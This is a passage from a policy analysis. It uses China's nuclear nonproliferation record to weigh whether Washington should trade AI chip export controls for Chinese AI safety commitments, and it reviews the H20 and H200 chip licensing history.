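The Zangger Committee requires inspections only at the plant that receives the goods. Since 1992 the NSG has applied the stricter rule that Moscow favoured in 1977, under which members may sell only to countries that open all their declared facilities to inspectors. Pakistan does not, so China could join the Zangger Committee and keep supplying Pakistan's power reactors, but the NSG's rules would stop it. This probably explains much of the seven-year gap between China joining the Committee and joining the NSG.

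China applied to join the NSG in 2004 and found a way to keep supplying reactors to Pakistan. On 5 May it signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma. On 28 May the NSG admitted China, with an exemption for contracts that members had signed before joining. The Bush administration supported China's application after an internal argument. An American official conceded to Congress that the US government had not seen the Chashma contract, but argued that membership would give other suppliers more influence over Chinese exports.

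China used the exemption to keep exporting reactors to Pakistan. In 2010 it confirmed plans for a third and a fourth reactor at Chashma, and said that a 2003 agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States said the plans were inconsistent with China's obligations and decided to oppose any special exemption. China built the reactors without one and later began a fifth. The reactors are under IAEA inspection. China could also argue that it was being treated unfairly, because the NSG had exempted India from the same rule in 2008 at the United States' urging. But the NSG had approved India's exemption, and it had not approved one for the new Chashma reactors.

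Unlike the NSG, the MTCR has never admitted China, which applied in 2004. American critics argued that membership would give China access to shared intelligence, protect it from some sanctions and let it obstruct decisions. China says it follows the MTCR's guidelines anyway.

### Why China changed

Evan Medeiros argues in *Reluctant Restraint*, the main scholarly history of the change, that American diplomacy played a "significant and enduring role". In his account, it helped Chinese officials gradually recognise that proliferation was dangerous, which changed their behaviour. He also gives a chapter to the growth of a Chinese community of arms control specialists. These explanations fit together because a government that joins the IAEA and negotiates over missile ranges needs specialists in both, and they may come to believe in the rules they work with.

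Kan describes sceptics who doubt that Beijing ever came to see nonproliferation as being in its own interest. They point out that China tended to make concessions just before summits. It issued rules on dual-use nuclear exports on 17 June 1998, twelve days before Clinton met Jiang in Beijing. It published its missile export rules in August 2002, just as an American official arrived to prepare Jiang's visit to President Bush's ranch in Texas. China also tried to use its restraint on exports to bargain over Taiwan. In 1998 it reportedly offered to stop selling missiles to Iran if Washington refused Taiwan missile defences, and in 2000 it reportedly warned that it would keep exporting missile technology if Taiwan got them. Medeiros (2001) called missile defence the central security dispute between China and the United States.

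The dates are good evidence that bargaining determined when China acted, but weaker evidence of why it kept some promises afterwards. Clinton's certification was needed only once, and China could have resumed nuclear cooperation with Iran after that. The threat of losing future export licences may have deterred it, but China had other suppliers. It already ran French reactors, and Russia was also bidding for its contracts.

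By the late 1990s, China's original motive for nuclear exports was also fading. It was now a major trading nation, so a few sales of uranium or magnets mattered much less to its finances than in 1981, and its reputation mattered more. In 1984 it was the only recognised nuclear power with no civilian plants under IAEA inspection, and for years it was the only major nuclear supplier outside the NSG. The Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of May 1998 gave it another reason for caution, since both countries are its neighbours and India cited Chinese help to Pakistan to justify its tests.

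Sanctions had mixed effects. From 2006, several companies that Washington had punished, including the arms maker NORINCO, set up offices to check their own exports and sought training from American experts. Kan regards this as a sign that the penalties hurt them. But about half the Chinese organisations under sanctions in the Bush years were repeat offenders, and in 2011 NORINCO was among three companies that tried to sell $200 million of weapons to Libya's Muammar Qaddafi despite a UN embargo.

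American offers and threats seem to have worked where China's interest was commercial, but to have achieved much less where it was strategic. China gave up large nuclear projects in Iran, which were mostly business, but it has continued to build reactors in Pakistan, a close partner and a counterweight to India.

### Is China's record poor?

In his May 2026 article on AI talks, McGuire says that China's record of keeping its arms control commitments "is poor". He gives no examples, but there are plenty from the 1980s and 1990s. Less than two years after the transfers that Khan described, Zhao said that China did not help others develop nuclear weapons. Two former American weapons designers say that China tested a bomb for Pakistan in 1990. China broke its 1992 missile promise within months, and probably did the same with its 2000 promise. Its reactor exports also breached the NSG's rules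 as Washington reads them.

McGuire's description is too harsh for the nuclear record since 1997. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2026 briefing, official US sources indicate that the Chinese government has ended its direct role in nuclear and missile proliferation. The government once handed over bomb designs, but the accusations it faces now are mainly about companies that sell metals, valves and electronics. That is a large improvement, even if it took repeated promises.

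Beijing still bears some responsibility for those companies. The US sanctioned one Chinese trader, Li Fangwei, and his firms 14 times between 2004 and 2014 for supplying Iran's missile programme. China never arrested him, although foreign reporters reached him by telephone. Van Diepen said in 2017 that when a government fails for 20 years to devote enough effort to stopping such sales, "over time it becomes a choice".

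China has therefore been more reliable in restraining its government and large state companies than in restraining small private traders. A Chinese promise to withhold AI models would bind only a few large developers, and it would be easier to check than the promise about M-11s, which took Washington eight years to settle. But a promise to stop chip smuggling would involve the small traders that Beijing has policed badly.

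McGuire also argues that Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which he credits with making American and Soviet leaders take arms control seriously. That may be why Beijing still resists limits on its own weapons. But China changed its export policy between 1984 and 2004 without such a crisis, so a narrower agreement about what China supplies to others does not seem to require one.

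### How far the precedent reaches

China joined the NSG 20 years after it joined the IAEA. At that pace, an AI agreement would be useless because the models it covered would be obsolete long before China joined. But China made its most important nuclear commitments in the 18 months between its May 1996 pledge and the October 1997 summit, when Washington had a specific reward to offer and both presidents wanted a success. A similarly specific offer on AI might produce results faster than the 20-year history suggests.

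But before China joined the NPT, it had already given Pakistan the bomb design, which Khan later sold on. Beijing could stop further transfers, but it could not recall the design, just as a developer cannot recall an open-weight model.

China also joined a system that others had built, and it already had nuclear weapons when it joined. Accepting the NPT did not require it to give up a capability or stay behind a rival. China did not write the main rules of the NSG or push other suppliers to obey them. Its record is therefore better evidence of whether it might follow the rules of an AI regime than of whether it could act as a co-guarantor. McGuire made a similar point to Mallaby, who had proposed the NPT as a model for AI, by noting that China had joined the treaty only in 1992.

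The two inducements also carried different risks for Washington. China had made bomb material in its own military reactors since the 1960s, so Westinghouse's power reactors would add almost nothing to its arsenal. Satellite launches were more sensitive because launch rockets use much of the same technology as long-range missiles. Congress feared that American companies were helping China improve its missiles, and in 1998 it tightened control of satellite exports. The two governments renewed the nuclear agreement in 2015, but Congress still bars satellite exports to China. AI chips are more like the satellites than the reactors, because Washington would be offering the very goods China needs to catch up.

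## Should Washington offer looser controls for Chinese commitments?

Washington once traded nuclear reactors and, less successfully, satellite launches for Chinese restraint. Few of the American experts now writing about AI talks want to do the same with chips. Sebastian Mallaby would consider it. Chris McGuire and the AI company Anthropic want tighter controls first, and several specialists at Carnegie and Brookings want to keep chips out of safety talks altogether.

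### Mallaby's sweetener

Mallaby supported the controls in a Washington Post essay in January 2023. His doubts began after DeepSeek's success and grew after he spent eight days in China in 2026, where people brought up AI safety before he did. He told The Wire China that he would not give up the controls unilaterally. But he thought the trade was worth considering if a joint regime required "the sweetener of removing or loosening the chip controls", since China was only about six months behind anyway.

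In return, he wants both governments to review models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and to ban powerful open-weight models. He expects other countries to go along because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he compared this arrangement to the NPT's bargain over civilian reactors. Countries that accepted the limits would get help obtaining AI.

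The ban on open weights is the core of Mallaby's proposal. He gave the example of a large cyberattack in Mexico, in which the attackers used Claude and ChatGPT until Anthropic and OpenAI cut them off. No company can cut off an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model.

Mallaby admits that his evidence about China is thin. He had about 30 conversations, mostly with academics and people in technology companies. His book's Chinese translator told him that the elite discussed safety but that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything except accelerate. Mallaby concludes only that Washington should try for a deal, and says he is not at all certain it would get one.

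### Pressure first

McGuire sees three ways to make Beijing negotiate seriously:

1. Loosen the controls, let China catch up, and hope that it keeps its promises and does not use its new AI against the United States.
2. Tighten the controls as far as possible while holding talks on safety alone.
3. Leave things as they are and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to change Beijing's priorities.

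He rejects the first as a gamble on Chinese goodwill and the third as a gamble on a disaster. No one can plan for a disaster that is frightening enough to prompt agreements but still survivable, although the missile crisis did lead Washington and Moscow to sign a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year.

That leaves what McGuire calls "maximum pressure". If Beijing saw a wide and growing gap and feared what American AI could do to it, he argues, it would accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI. He expects that even "modest constraints" on the United States would then be enough. He is therefore willing to offer American restraint in a deal, but never chips. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons.

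McGuire agrees with Mallaby that governments should limit powerful open-weight models, and that neither Washington nor Beijing wants a model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to build. He also mentions that American officials quietly worked with the Russians on locks that stop a thief from arming a stolen nuclear weapon, while the two countries opposed each other on most other matters.

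Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper published on the day Trump met Xi in Beijing, makes a similar case. Anthropic wants Washington to stop chip smuggling, the use of foreign data centres and distillation, which it thinks could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but says they will go best while the United States is far ahead. It argues that in a close race, companies would release models without proper testing and governments would delay regulation for fear of falling behind.

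Some of Anthropic's evidence concerns how careful Chinese developers are. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. When US government testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are good reasons to worry about Chinese models, but they do not show that pressure would make the models safer. A lab short of chips may well use fewer of them for testing. American labs also race one another, and a longer lead over China would not stop that. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome.

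Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that Anthropic had not explained how safety talks could deepen under the tighter restrictions. Telling the world that Chinese AI depends on theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier", he wrote in a post quoted by the news site Domino Theory. In November 2026, Beijing protested against the remote-access rule but still reached an understanding on military AI three days later. This was only a partial test of Triolo's warning, which was about technical work, and neither government has reported the technical exchange they had planned for that month.

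The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticizes the paper's timetable. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, but the new paper centers on 2028. A short embargo is much easier to defend than a long one, and if the decisive period keeps moving later, China has more time to build its own chip industry.

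### Keeping chips out of the talks

Singer writes that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety commitments, and that a grand bargain to end the competition is "neither realistic nor desirable". He wants narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks. For example, the two sides could compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. American companies would advise their government on what it could safely share.

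Singer does not explain at length why chips should stay out of it, but his Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan does. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country takes precautions for its own sake, whatever the other does, and the two share methods. If a method made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to have it. But he says safety is too hard a problem for anyone to solve as a "half-hearted concession". If Chinese officials only want to talk about chips, he would walk away from the talks.

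Sheehan's argument is convincing for research and testing, where an unwilling lab can easily make only a token effort, but less convincing for promises simply not to do something. A company does not have to care about bioterrorism to keep a model's weights on its own servers. China's 1997 promise to start no new nuclear projects in Iran was a concession made before a summit, yet China seems to have kept the main part of it.

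MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would exclude even more. They do not want the AI talks to be a negotiation, and their agenda would leave out export controls, Chinese access to the best American models and pressure on China to give up open release. They reject giving China better chips in return for limits on its open models, arguing that Beijing would see such pressure as another way to hold it back and that Washington places no such limits on American companies. They leave room for limits on releases later, once the two sides trust each other more.

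MacCarthy and Schonander base their proposal on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which Biden and Xi each said that humans should control the decision to use them. Neither leader made his position conditional on the other's. Talks of this kind are probably the easiest to keep going. But a nonproliferation regime needs China to withhold things it would otherwise sell or give away. If each country acts independently, that will happen only if Beijing decides by itself that some models are too dangerous to publish. The proposal would also exclude from the talks the most obvious concession each side could offer.

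A small poll suggests that former officials expect little from AI talks with China. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven people who had taken part in official dialogues with China and six who work on unofficial AI dialogues to rate the chance of progress on twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The respondents were Kimmel's own contacts and their referrals, so the results are weak evidence by themselves, but the group with experience in official talks was less hopeful about nearly every topic.

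Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, also wants export controls to stay in the economic talks. Keeping them separate from the AI dialogue is harder now that the dialogue is part of those talks.

### The choice in 2022

Mallaby's deeper criticism is of the original decision. He told McGuire on the podcast that in 2022 officials could have given priority either to keeping powerful AI from China or to keeping it from terrorists, rogue states and anyone else. They "kind of needed to choose", he said, because China would not help with the second goal while under embargo. In his view, Washington could instead have told Beijing that both countries were going to have this technology and should jointly control how it spread.

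McGuire answered that officials had considered this and rejected it for two reasons. They thought managing AI jointly with China would be "profoundly more risky" than having a large American lead, and that they could get and keep such a lead. They also thought Beijing would not cooperate in good faith, so the United States would give away its technology and end up losing.

The first reason would have been enough by itself, since officials who preferred a large lead to joint management would have wanted the controls even if China had been eager to help. The controls were therefore not a fallback after diplomacy had failed. The second reason may be true, but Washington did not test it in official talks on AI before imposing the controls.

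*Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) offers some independent support for McGuire's view of Chinese attitudes. In it, an American visitor describes telling a counterpart in Beijing how Washington and Moscow had built nuclear coordination after the missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." But people who distrust arms control may still accept particular agreements, and Beijing has since accepted two on military AI. McGuire wrote in May that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which the two countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The November understanding suggests that he was too pessimistic, though its text is still unpublished.

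Mallaby's claim is too strong as well. The Soviet Union helped to restrict nuclear exports while it was under COCOM's embargo, so a country can sometimes embargo a rival and still recruit its help. Mallaby now says that Washington could start talks with the controls in place. Before ChatGPT, few people outside the AI labs expected models to improve as fast as they did, so an American proposal to contain them jointly might have puzzled Beijing more than attracted it.

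Washington was probably choosing which danger to emphasize. It put the danger from China first and made it harder to get China's help against AI proliferation. Lifting the controls now would not restore the situation of 2022, because Beijing has learned that its access to chips depends on American politics. Still, governments usually regain some trust by withdrawing a hostile measure and lose more by adding to it.

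### Would a wider lead make China sign?

McGuire's strategy depends on how Beijing would react to falling further behind. Suppose Beijing values catching up at 100 and thinks it has a 50% chance of doing so if it refuses a deal. It will then sign a deal that is worth more than 50 to it. Tighter controls reduce its chance of catching up. If they cut that chance to 25%, Beijing will sign a deal worth more than 25.

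But a wider lead can also reduce what Washington offers. The further ahead the United States is, the less it gains from Chinese restraint and the less willing it will be to limit itself. If, to use invented numbers, the best American offer is worth 40 to Beijing before the tightening and 20 afterwards, there is no deal in either case. McGuire does not explain why a government with an 18-month lead would agree to limits that the present one refuses with a lead of about six months.

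Fear might also raise V. McGuire wants Beijing to see American AI as a profound risk to its security. But Miles Brundage and Grace Werner warn in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that if Chinese leaders thought American AI threatened the Party's rule, they might speed up plans to invade Taiwan, attack weak points in the chip supply chain, or merge their AI companies into one national champion. Leaders this afraid might sign an agreement, but they might equally decide that signing was too dangerous.

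The history of nuclear weapons mostly counts against McGuire's argument. The United States has had a far larger arsenal than China ever since China's first test, and this has not persuaded Beijing to limit its own. Kimmel thinks China is now racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position, and that it may do the same in AI. But the comparison is imperfect. A few hundred warheads can deter an enemy that has thousands, so China could tolerate having fewer. Weaker AI might not protect Chinese networks from stronger AI, and in that case being behind would be more dangerous for China and a deal would be more attractive.

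Bessent believes the American lead already helps. He told CNBC in May that he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. He may be right, but those discussions have so far required very little of either side. China may be willing to talk because it is behind, but still be unwilling to accept limits.

McGuire's better argument is that tighter controls would slow Chinese developers and so delay dangerous open-weight models, whether or not Beijing signed an agreement. It does not depend on how Chinese leaders think.

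### Leverage that no one plans to spend

Pressure works as leverage only if the other side believes that concessions will end it. McGuire wants the United States to make the largest possible lead a lasting aim, and he writes that safety talks should not cover export controls. A Chinese official who took both positions seriously would conclude that no promise about AI could get the controls lifted. McGuire could reply that Washington would limit its own AI in return, but Trump and Kratsios have ruled that out for now, so the United States is applying pressure without offering China any relief from it.

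Washington has given away some of its leverage. When it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, it attached a 25% tariff, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). It did not ask for a safety commitment. If Washington will allow chip sales in return for revenue, it is odd to say that the chips are too valuable to exchange for a promise not to publish dangerous models.

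The president may soon have less freedom to trade looser controls for Chinese commitments. Support for tighter controls grew in Congress after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Other provisions would make companies track their chips and press allies to restrict more chipmaking tools. If these measures became law, Beijing would have to consider whether a president could keep his promises.

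Analysts also disagree about how long the leverage will last. Chatham House argues that chips are becoming less useful as a choke point because smugglers evade the controls, developers find ways to do more with less computing power, and countries gain as much from spreading AI through their economies as from having the best model. It proposes adding other controls, such as training thresholds and checks on who rents computing power or queries a model. It does not discuss trading chip controls for Chinese commitments, but if it is right that the leverage is shrinking, Washington should make a deal soon. If McGuire is right that the shortage will hurt China more by 2027 or 2028, Washington should wait for better terms. The evidence so far is mixed, since the gap in computing power is growing but the gap in models is not.

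MacCarthy doubts that Beijing wants the chips at all. He writes that it would rather accept weaker Huawei chips for a time than depend permanently on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Chinese customs officers' refusal to let H200s in supports his view. Chinese companies see it differently, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge". But the government would sign any agreement, and it probably values the chips less than Washington assumes.

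Washington could offer something other than chips in return for Chinese commitments. In the 1960s Moscow got an assurance about West Germany but no relief from the embargo. Brundage and Werner suggest that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not mean to use AI to destabilise the Chinese government. This would require little of Washington and would address something Chinese leaders care about a great deal. But they would find the assurance very hard to believe or check, particularly if Washington were tightening its chip rules at the same time.

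### What would China promise?

The five promises below are the ones that would matter most, and they differ greatly in how well Washington could check them.

| Chinese promise | How Washington could check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish models above a set level of capability | A public release is visible to everyone | No one can recall the model, and the two sides may dispute the level |
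| To test models before release | Compare methods and repeat the tests on released models | A lab could test weakly or hide bad results |
| Not to supply AI chips to certain countries | Customs records, intelligence and a chip registry | Small shipments and private traders are easy to miss |
| To cap the size of training runs | Inspect data centres and track chips | Hidden clusters |
| To keep humans in charge of military AI | Almost no way | Either side could change its software unseen |

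McGuire writes that any agreement would currently be "impossible to verify". He is right about military software but wrong about publication, because a breach would be public within hours. He also expects a future China to keep its word because superior American models would detect any cheating, but he does not explain how they would do so.

According to Kimmel, a 2015 agreement between the US and China soon failed because of its wording. The two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of" helping their own companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent. An AI agreement would have a better chance if each promise concerned an act that outsiders can observe. A promise not to publish the weights of a model that fails a particular test would meet that standard if the two sides could agree on the test, but a promise to "prevent malicious use" would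 not.

A promise not to publish open models would also have to bind American companies, or Beijing would have good reason to call it containment. That would be difficult in Washington. The Trump administration encouraged open models and praised their "geostrategic value" in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, and McGuire warned on the podcast that restricting them raises constitutional free-speech questions. Mallaby replied that an American ban would be pointless if Chinese companies went on publishing, so the two bans would have to take effect at the same time.

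### No one has named a price

No one seems to have published a chips-for-safety proposal that says how many chips Washington would release and when, what China would do in return, and who would check. Mallaby does not say which controls he would loosen. Brundage and Werner support a transactional "AI deal" but give no quantities or dates. They would verify the deal by tracking the use of computing power, and they cite a Cold War experiment in verifying nuclear test limits.

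Chinese experts have been no more specific. Cai Cuihong's conditions, as summarised in the newsletter AI Safety in China, include reciprocity and a limited scope, covering risks such as cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. These are principles for a dialogue and don't set out what each side would trade. The numerical thresholds in Beijing's October draft are more precise, but Beijing presented them as its own export rules and asked for nothing in return.

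The proposals that do contain numbers are for much broader agreements. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap training and set a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, describes Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5% of chips through audited sites and would need one to two years to develop the technology to check each other's compliance.

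Even at 98.5%, 90,000 of the 6 million AI chips that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 could go missing, probably enough for a cluster more powerful than Huawei's at Horinger. Kimmel also thinks Beijing may see such plans as a covert way to contain China. Plan A's supporters have not settled what to do about the controls in the meantime. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox lists "enforcing or repealing export controls" among the useful first steps. It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would not initially require trading looser chip controls for Chinese commitments.

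Washington has good reason to refuse to loosen chip controls broadly in return for general promises about safety. It could not tell whether China had kept those promises, and Sheehan is right that safety work done reluctantly is worth little. A narrower deal is worth drafting. China would promise that no Chinese company would publish a model above a stated threshold until the model had passed agreed tests of whether it could help users carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Washington would hold American companies to the same rule and license the export of a stated number of chips to China.

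The threshold of 10²⁶ operations that both governments have used in their rules would be a starting point, but it is probably too high, because developers keep learning to get more capability from less computation. Negotiators would have to add a test of what a model can do and revise it often. They would also have to decide how many chips to offer in exchange for such a promise, and neither government has publicly suggested a number.

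## Can Washington sell China finished chips but withhold the tools that make them?

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to Chinese companies while keeping its ban on the advanced tools China could use to make its own. Washington did not ask for any promise about AI in return for the chips. China has let in only a small part of them, so it is doubtful how much Washington would gain by offering more.

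### The case for splitting chips from tools

The Biden administration took broadly the same approach to chips and tools, limiting what China could buy and expecting it to fall further behind as American products improved. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, published in July 2025, calls this "freeze-in-place" and contrasts it with the "sliding scale" that the Trump administration seemed to be adopting for chips. On a sliding scale, Nvidia may sell China chips that compete with the best Chinese ones, and the limit rises as Huawei's chips improve, while the controls on tools stay the same.

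Selling chips is attractive partly because it makes money for Nvidia and the US Treasury, and partly because it keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Many of them write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and would have to rework them to run well on Huawei's chips, which use a less mature platform called CANN. As long as developers can buy from Nvidia, they have little reason to do that work, and Huawei earns less from them to spend on its next chip. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". Selling tools would defeat this purpose, because a country that could make good chips in quantity would not need Nvidia's. Nvidia also gains from the controls on tools, since they hold back its main Chinese competitor.

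The opposing case is that China can use chips to train and run models soon after delivery, while chipmaking tools may take years to affect the balance between the two countries. Rhodium adds that even chips suited only to running models would help China spread AI through its factories, which is one of Beijing's main economic aims.

Critics also doubt that Nvidia's sales would take much business from Huawei. Huawei cannot meet demand at home, so Nvidia's chips would mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's. The dependence argument would be stronger if Huawei had chips to spare. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would have about ten times the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, and delivering all the approved chips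 would have raised that by more than 40%.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20, the slow chip with fast memory, to comply with the 2023 rule. The chip earned Nvidia $12 billion to $15 billion in China in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Demand grew in early 2025, when Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent wanted H20s to run DeepSeek's models. On 9 April 2025, the day Washington raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed an export licence. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion as a result.

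Three months later Washington reversed itself. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump on 10 July, and on 14 July the company said officials had assured it they would grant licences. In August Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from selling the chip to China. His officials disagreed about what China had given in return. Lutnick suggested that the US had allowed the sales in exchange for access to rare earth magnets, although Bessent had told the Senate a few weeks earlier that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths".

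Trump went much further on 8 December 2025. He announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The best Chinese chip in wide use at the time was Huawei's Ascend 910C.

| | Nvidia H20 | Huawei Ascend 910C | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating speed (TPP) | About 2,400 | About 12,000 | About 15,800 |
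| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 128 gigabytes | 141 gigabytes |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Best suited to | Running models | Both, but with weaker software | Training and running models |
| Washington's policy | Licences available since July 2025 | Warned companies in 2025 that using Ascend chips could breach US controls | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| Beijing's policy | Told companies not to buy | Encourages purchases | Approves each purchase and limits imports |

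The H200 calculates more than six times as fast as the H20 but only about a third faster than Huawei's chip. On speed alone, it fits a sliding scale fairly well. But the comparison leaves out quantity, and Nvidia can make far more chips than Huawei can.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms for chip sales to China on 15 January. Officials would consider applications case by case, instead of normally refusing them, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The exporter had to certify that sales to China would not delay any American order or take factory capacity from American customers. It could ship China no more than half as many of the chips as it had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory also had to run tests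 in the United States on a sample from each shipment.

The testing requirement also helped the government collect its money, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China. A proclamation of 14 January put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips imported for use elsewhere, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

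BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than in Malaysia, where American officials could probably inspect them more easily.

By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese buyers. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, according to records made public by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved about a quarter of them. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads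 BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia says the process took more than half a year and the conditions were strict.

### Approved, not shipped

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the House records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". Brookings reported that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to Chinese companies by mid-May. On 14 July Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

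Sizable deliveries began only in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, citing the Financial Times, adds that Beijing wanted most of each company's allowance to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. About 600,000 chips were waiting there in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

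Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, who had just replaced Huang, announced on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether sales might resume.

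Three days later Bessent told CNBC there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to develop its own chips, AsiaOne reported. This is misleading if it suggests that Chinese companies did not want the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or over $800,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission from Washington, at a total list price of over $35 billion. For the H200, companies lacked permission from Beijing, where China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has to approve every purchase.

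### Why Beijing said no

Self-reliance is the most important reason. Brookings compares the policy to China's treatment of bank cards. In the early 2000s, regulators kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while the Chinese company UnionPay built its own network. Chinese merchants put up with worse service for years until UnionPay caught up. Beijing may similarly accept somewhat weaker AI models now to have a strong chip industry later.

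American policy in 2025 gave Beijing a further reason not to rely on Nvidia. Chinese companies had built services on the H20 when Washington cut it off without warning, then offered it again within 100 days. After that, Beijing would expect to lose the H200 too if Chinese developers did well with it. Lutnick's remark about addiction can only have helped those in Beijing who wanted to refuse the chips, since it is hard to make a country dependent once its government knows that is the plan.

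Chinese officials also gave security reasons. In July 2025 the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden functions for tracking it or shutting it down, which the company denied. The suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress were promoting the Chip Security Act, a bill to make chipmakers verify that each exported chip stays where its licence allows. This suspicion is a problem for a nonproliferation regime, because Belfield's registry would eventually rely on chips that help prove their own location, and Beijing has treated even the possibility of such a feature as a reason not to buy. It might accept a feature that its own engineers could inspect, but it would be unlikely to trust one that Nvidia had designed under American law.

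The restrictions protect Chinese chipmakers as well. In July 2026, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should give priority to Chinese chips for running them. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. The policy gives Huawei customers for running models, which its chips do best, while letting Chinese labs use Nvidia's chips for training, where the difference matters most. But Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which own AI labs, compete with Huawei in cloud computing and would rather not depend on it for chips.

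Brookings concluded in June that the United States had lost the Chinese market for good. The later deliveries suggest this was slightly overstated, since Beijing still wants some American chips for training. But they still do not support the argument that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology. China is using the H200 as a temporary supplement, in quantities its own planners choose. Rhodium also points out that a sliding scale gives Beijing another reason to support Huawei, because each better Huawei chip would push Washington to allow a better Nvidia one.

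### What Beijing has asked for

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Huawei depends on foreign memory for its AI chips, so looser controls would help China replace Nvidia. Washington was offering China more of Nvidia's products at the time.

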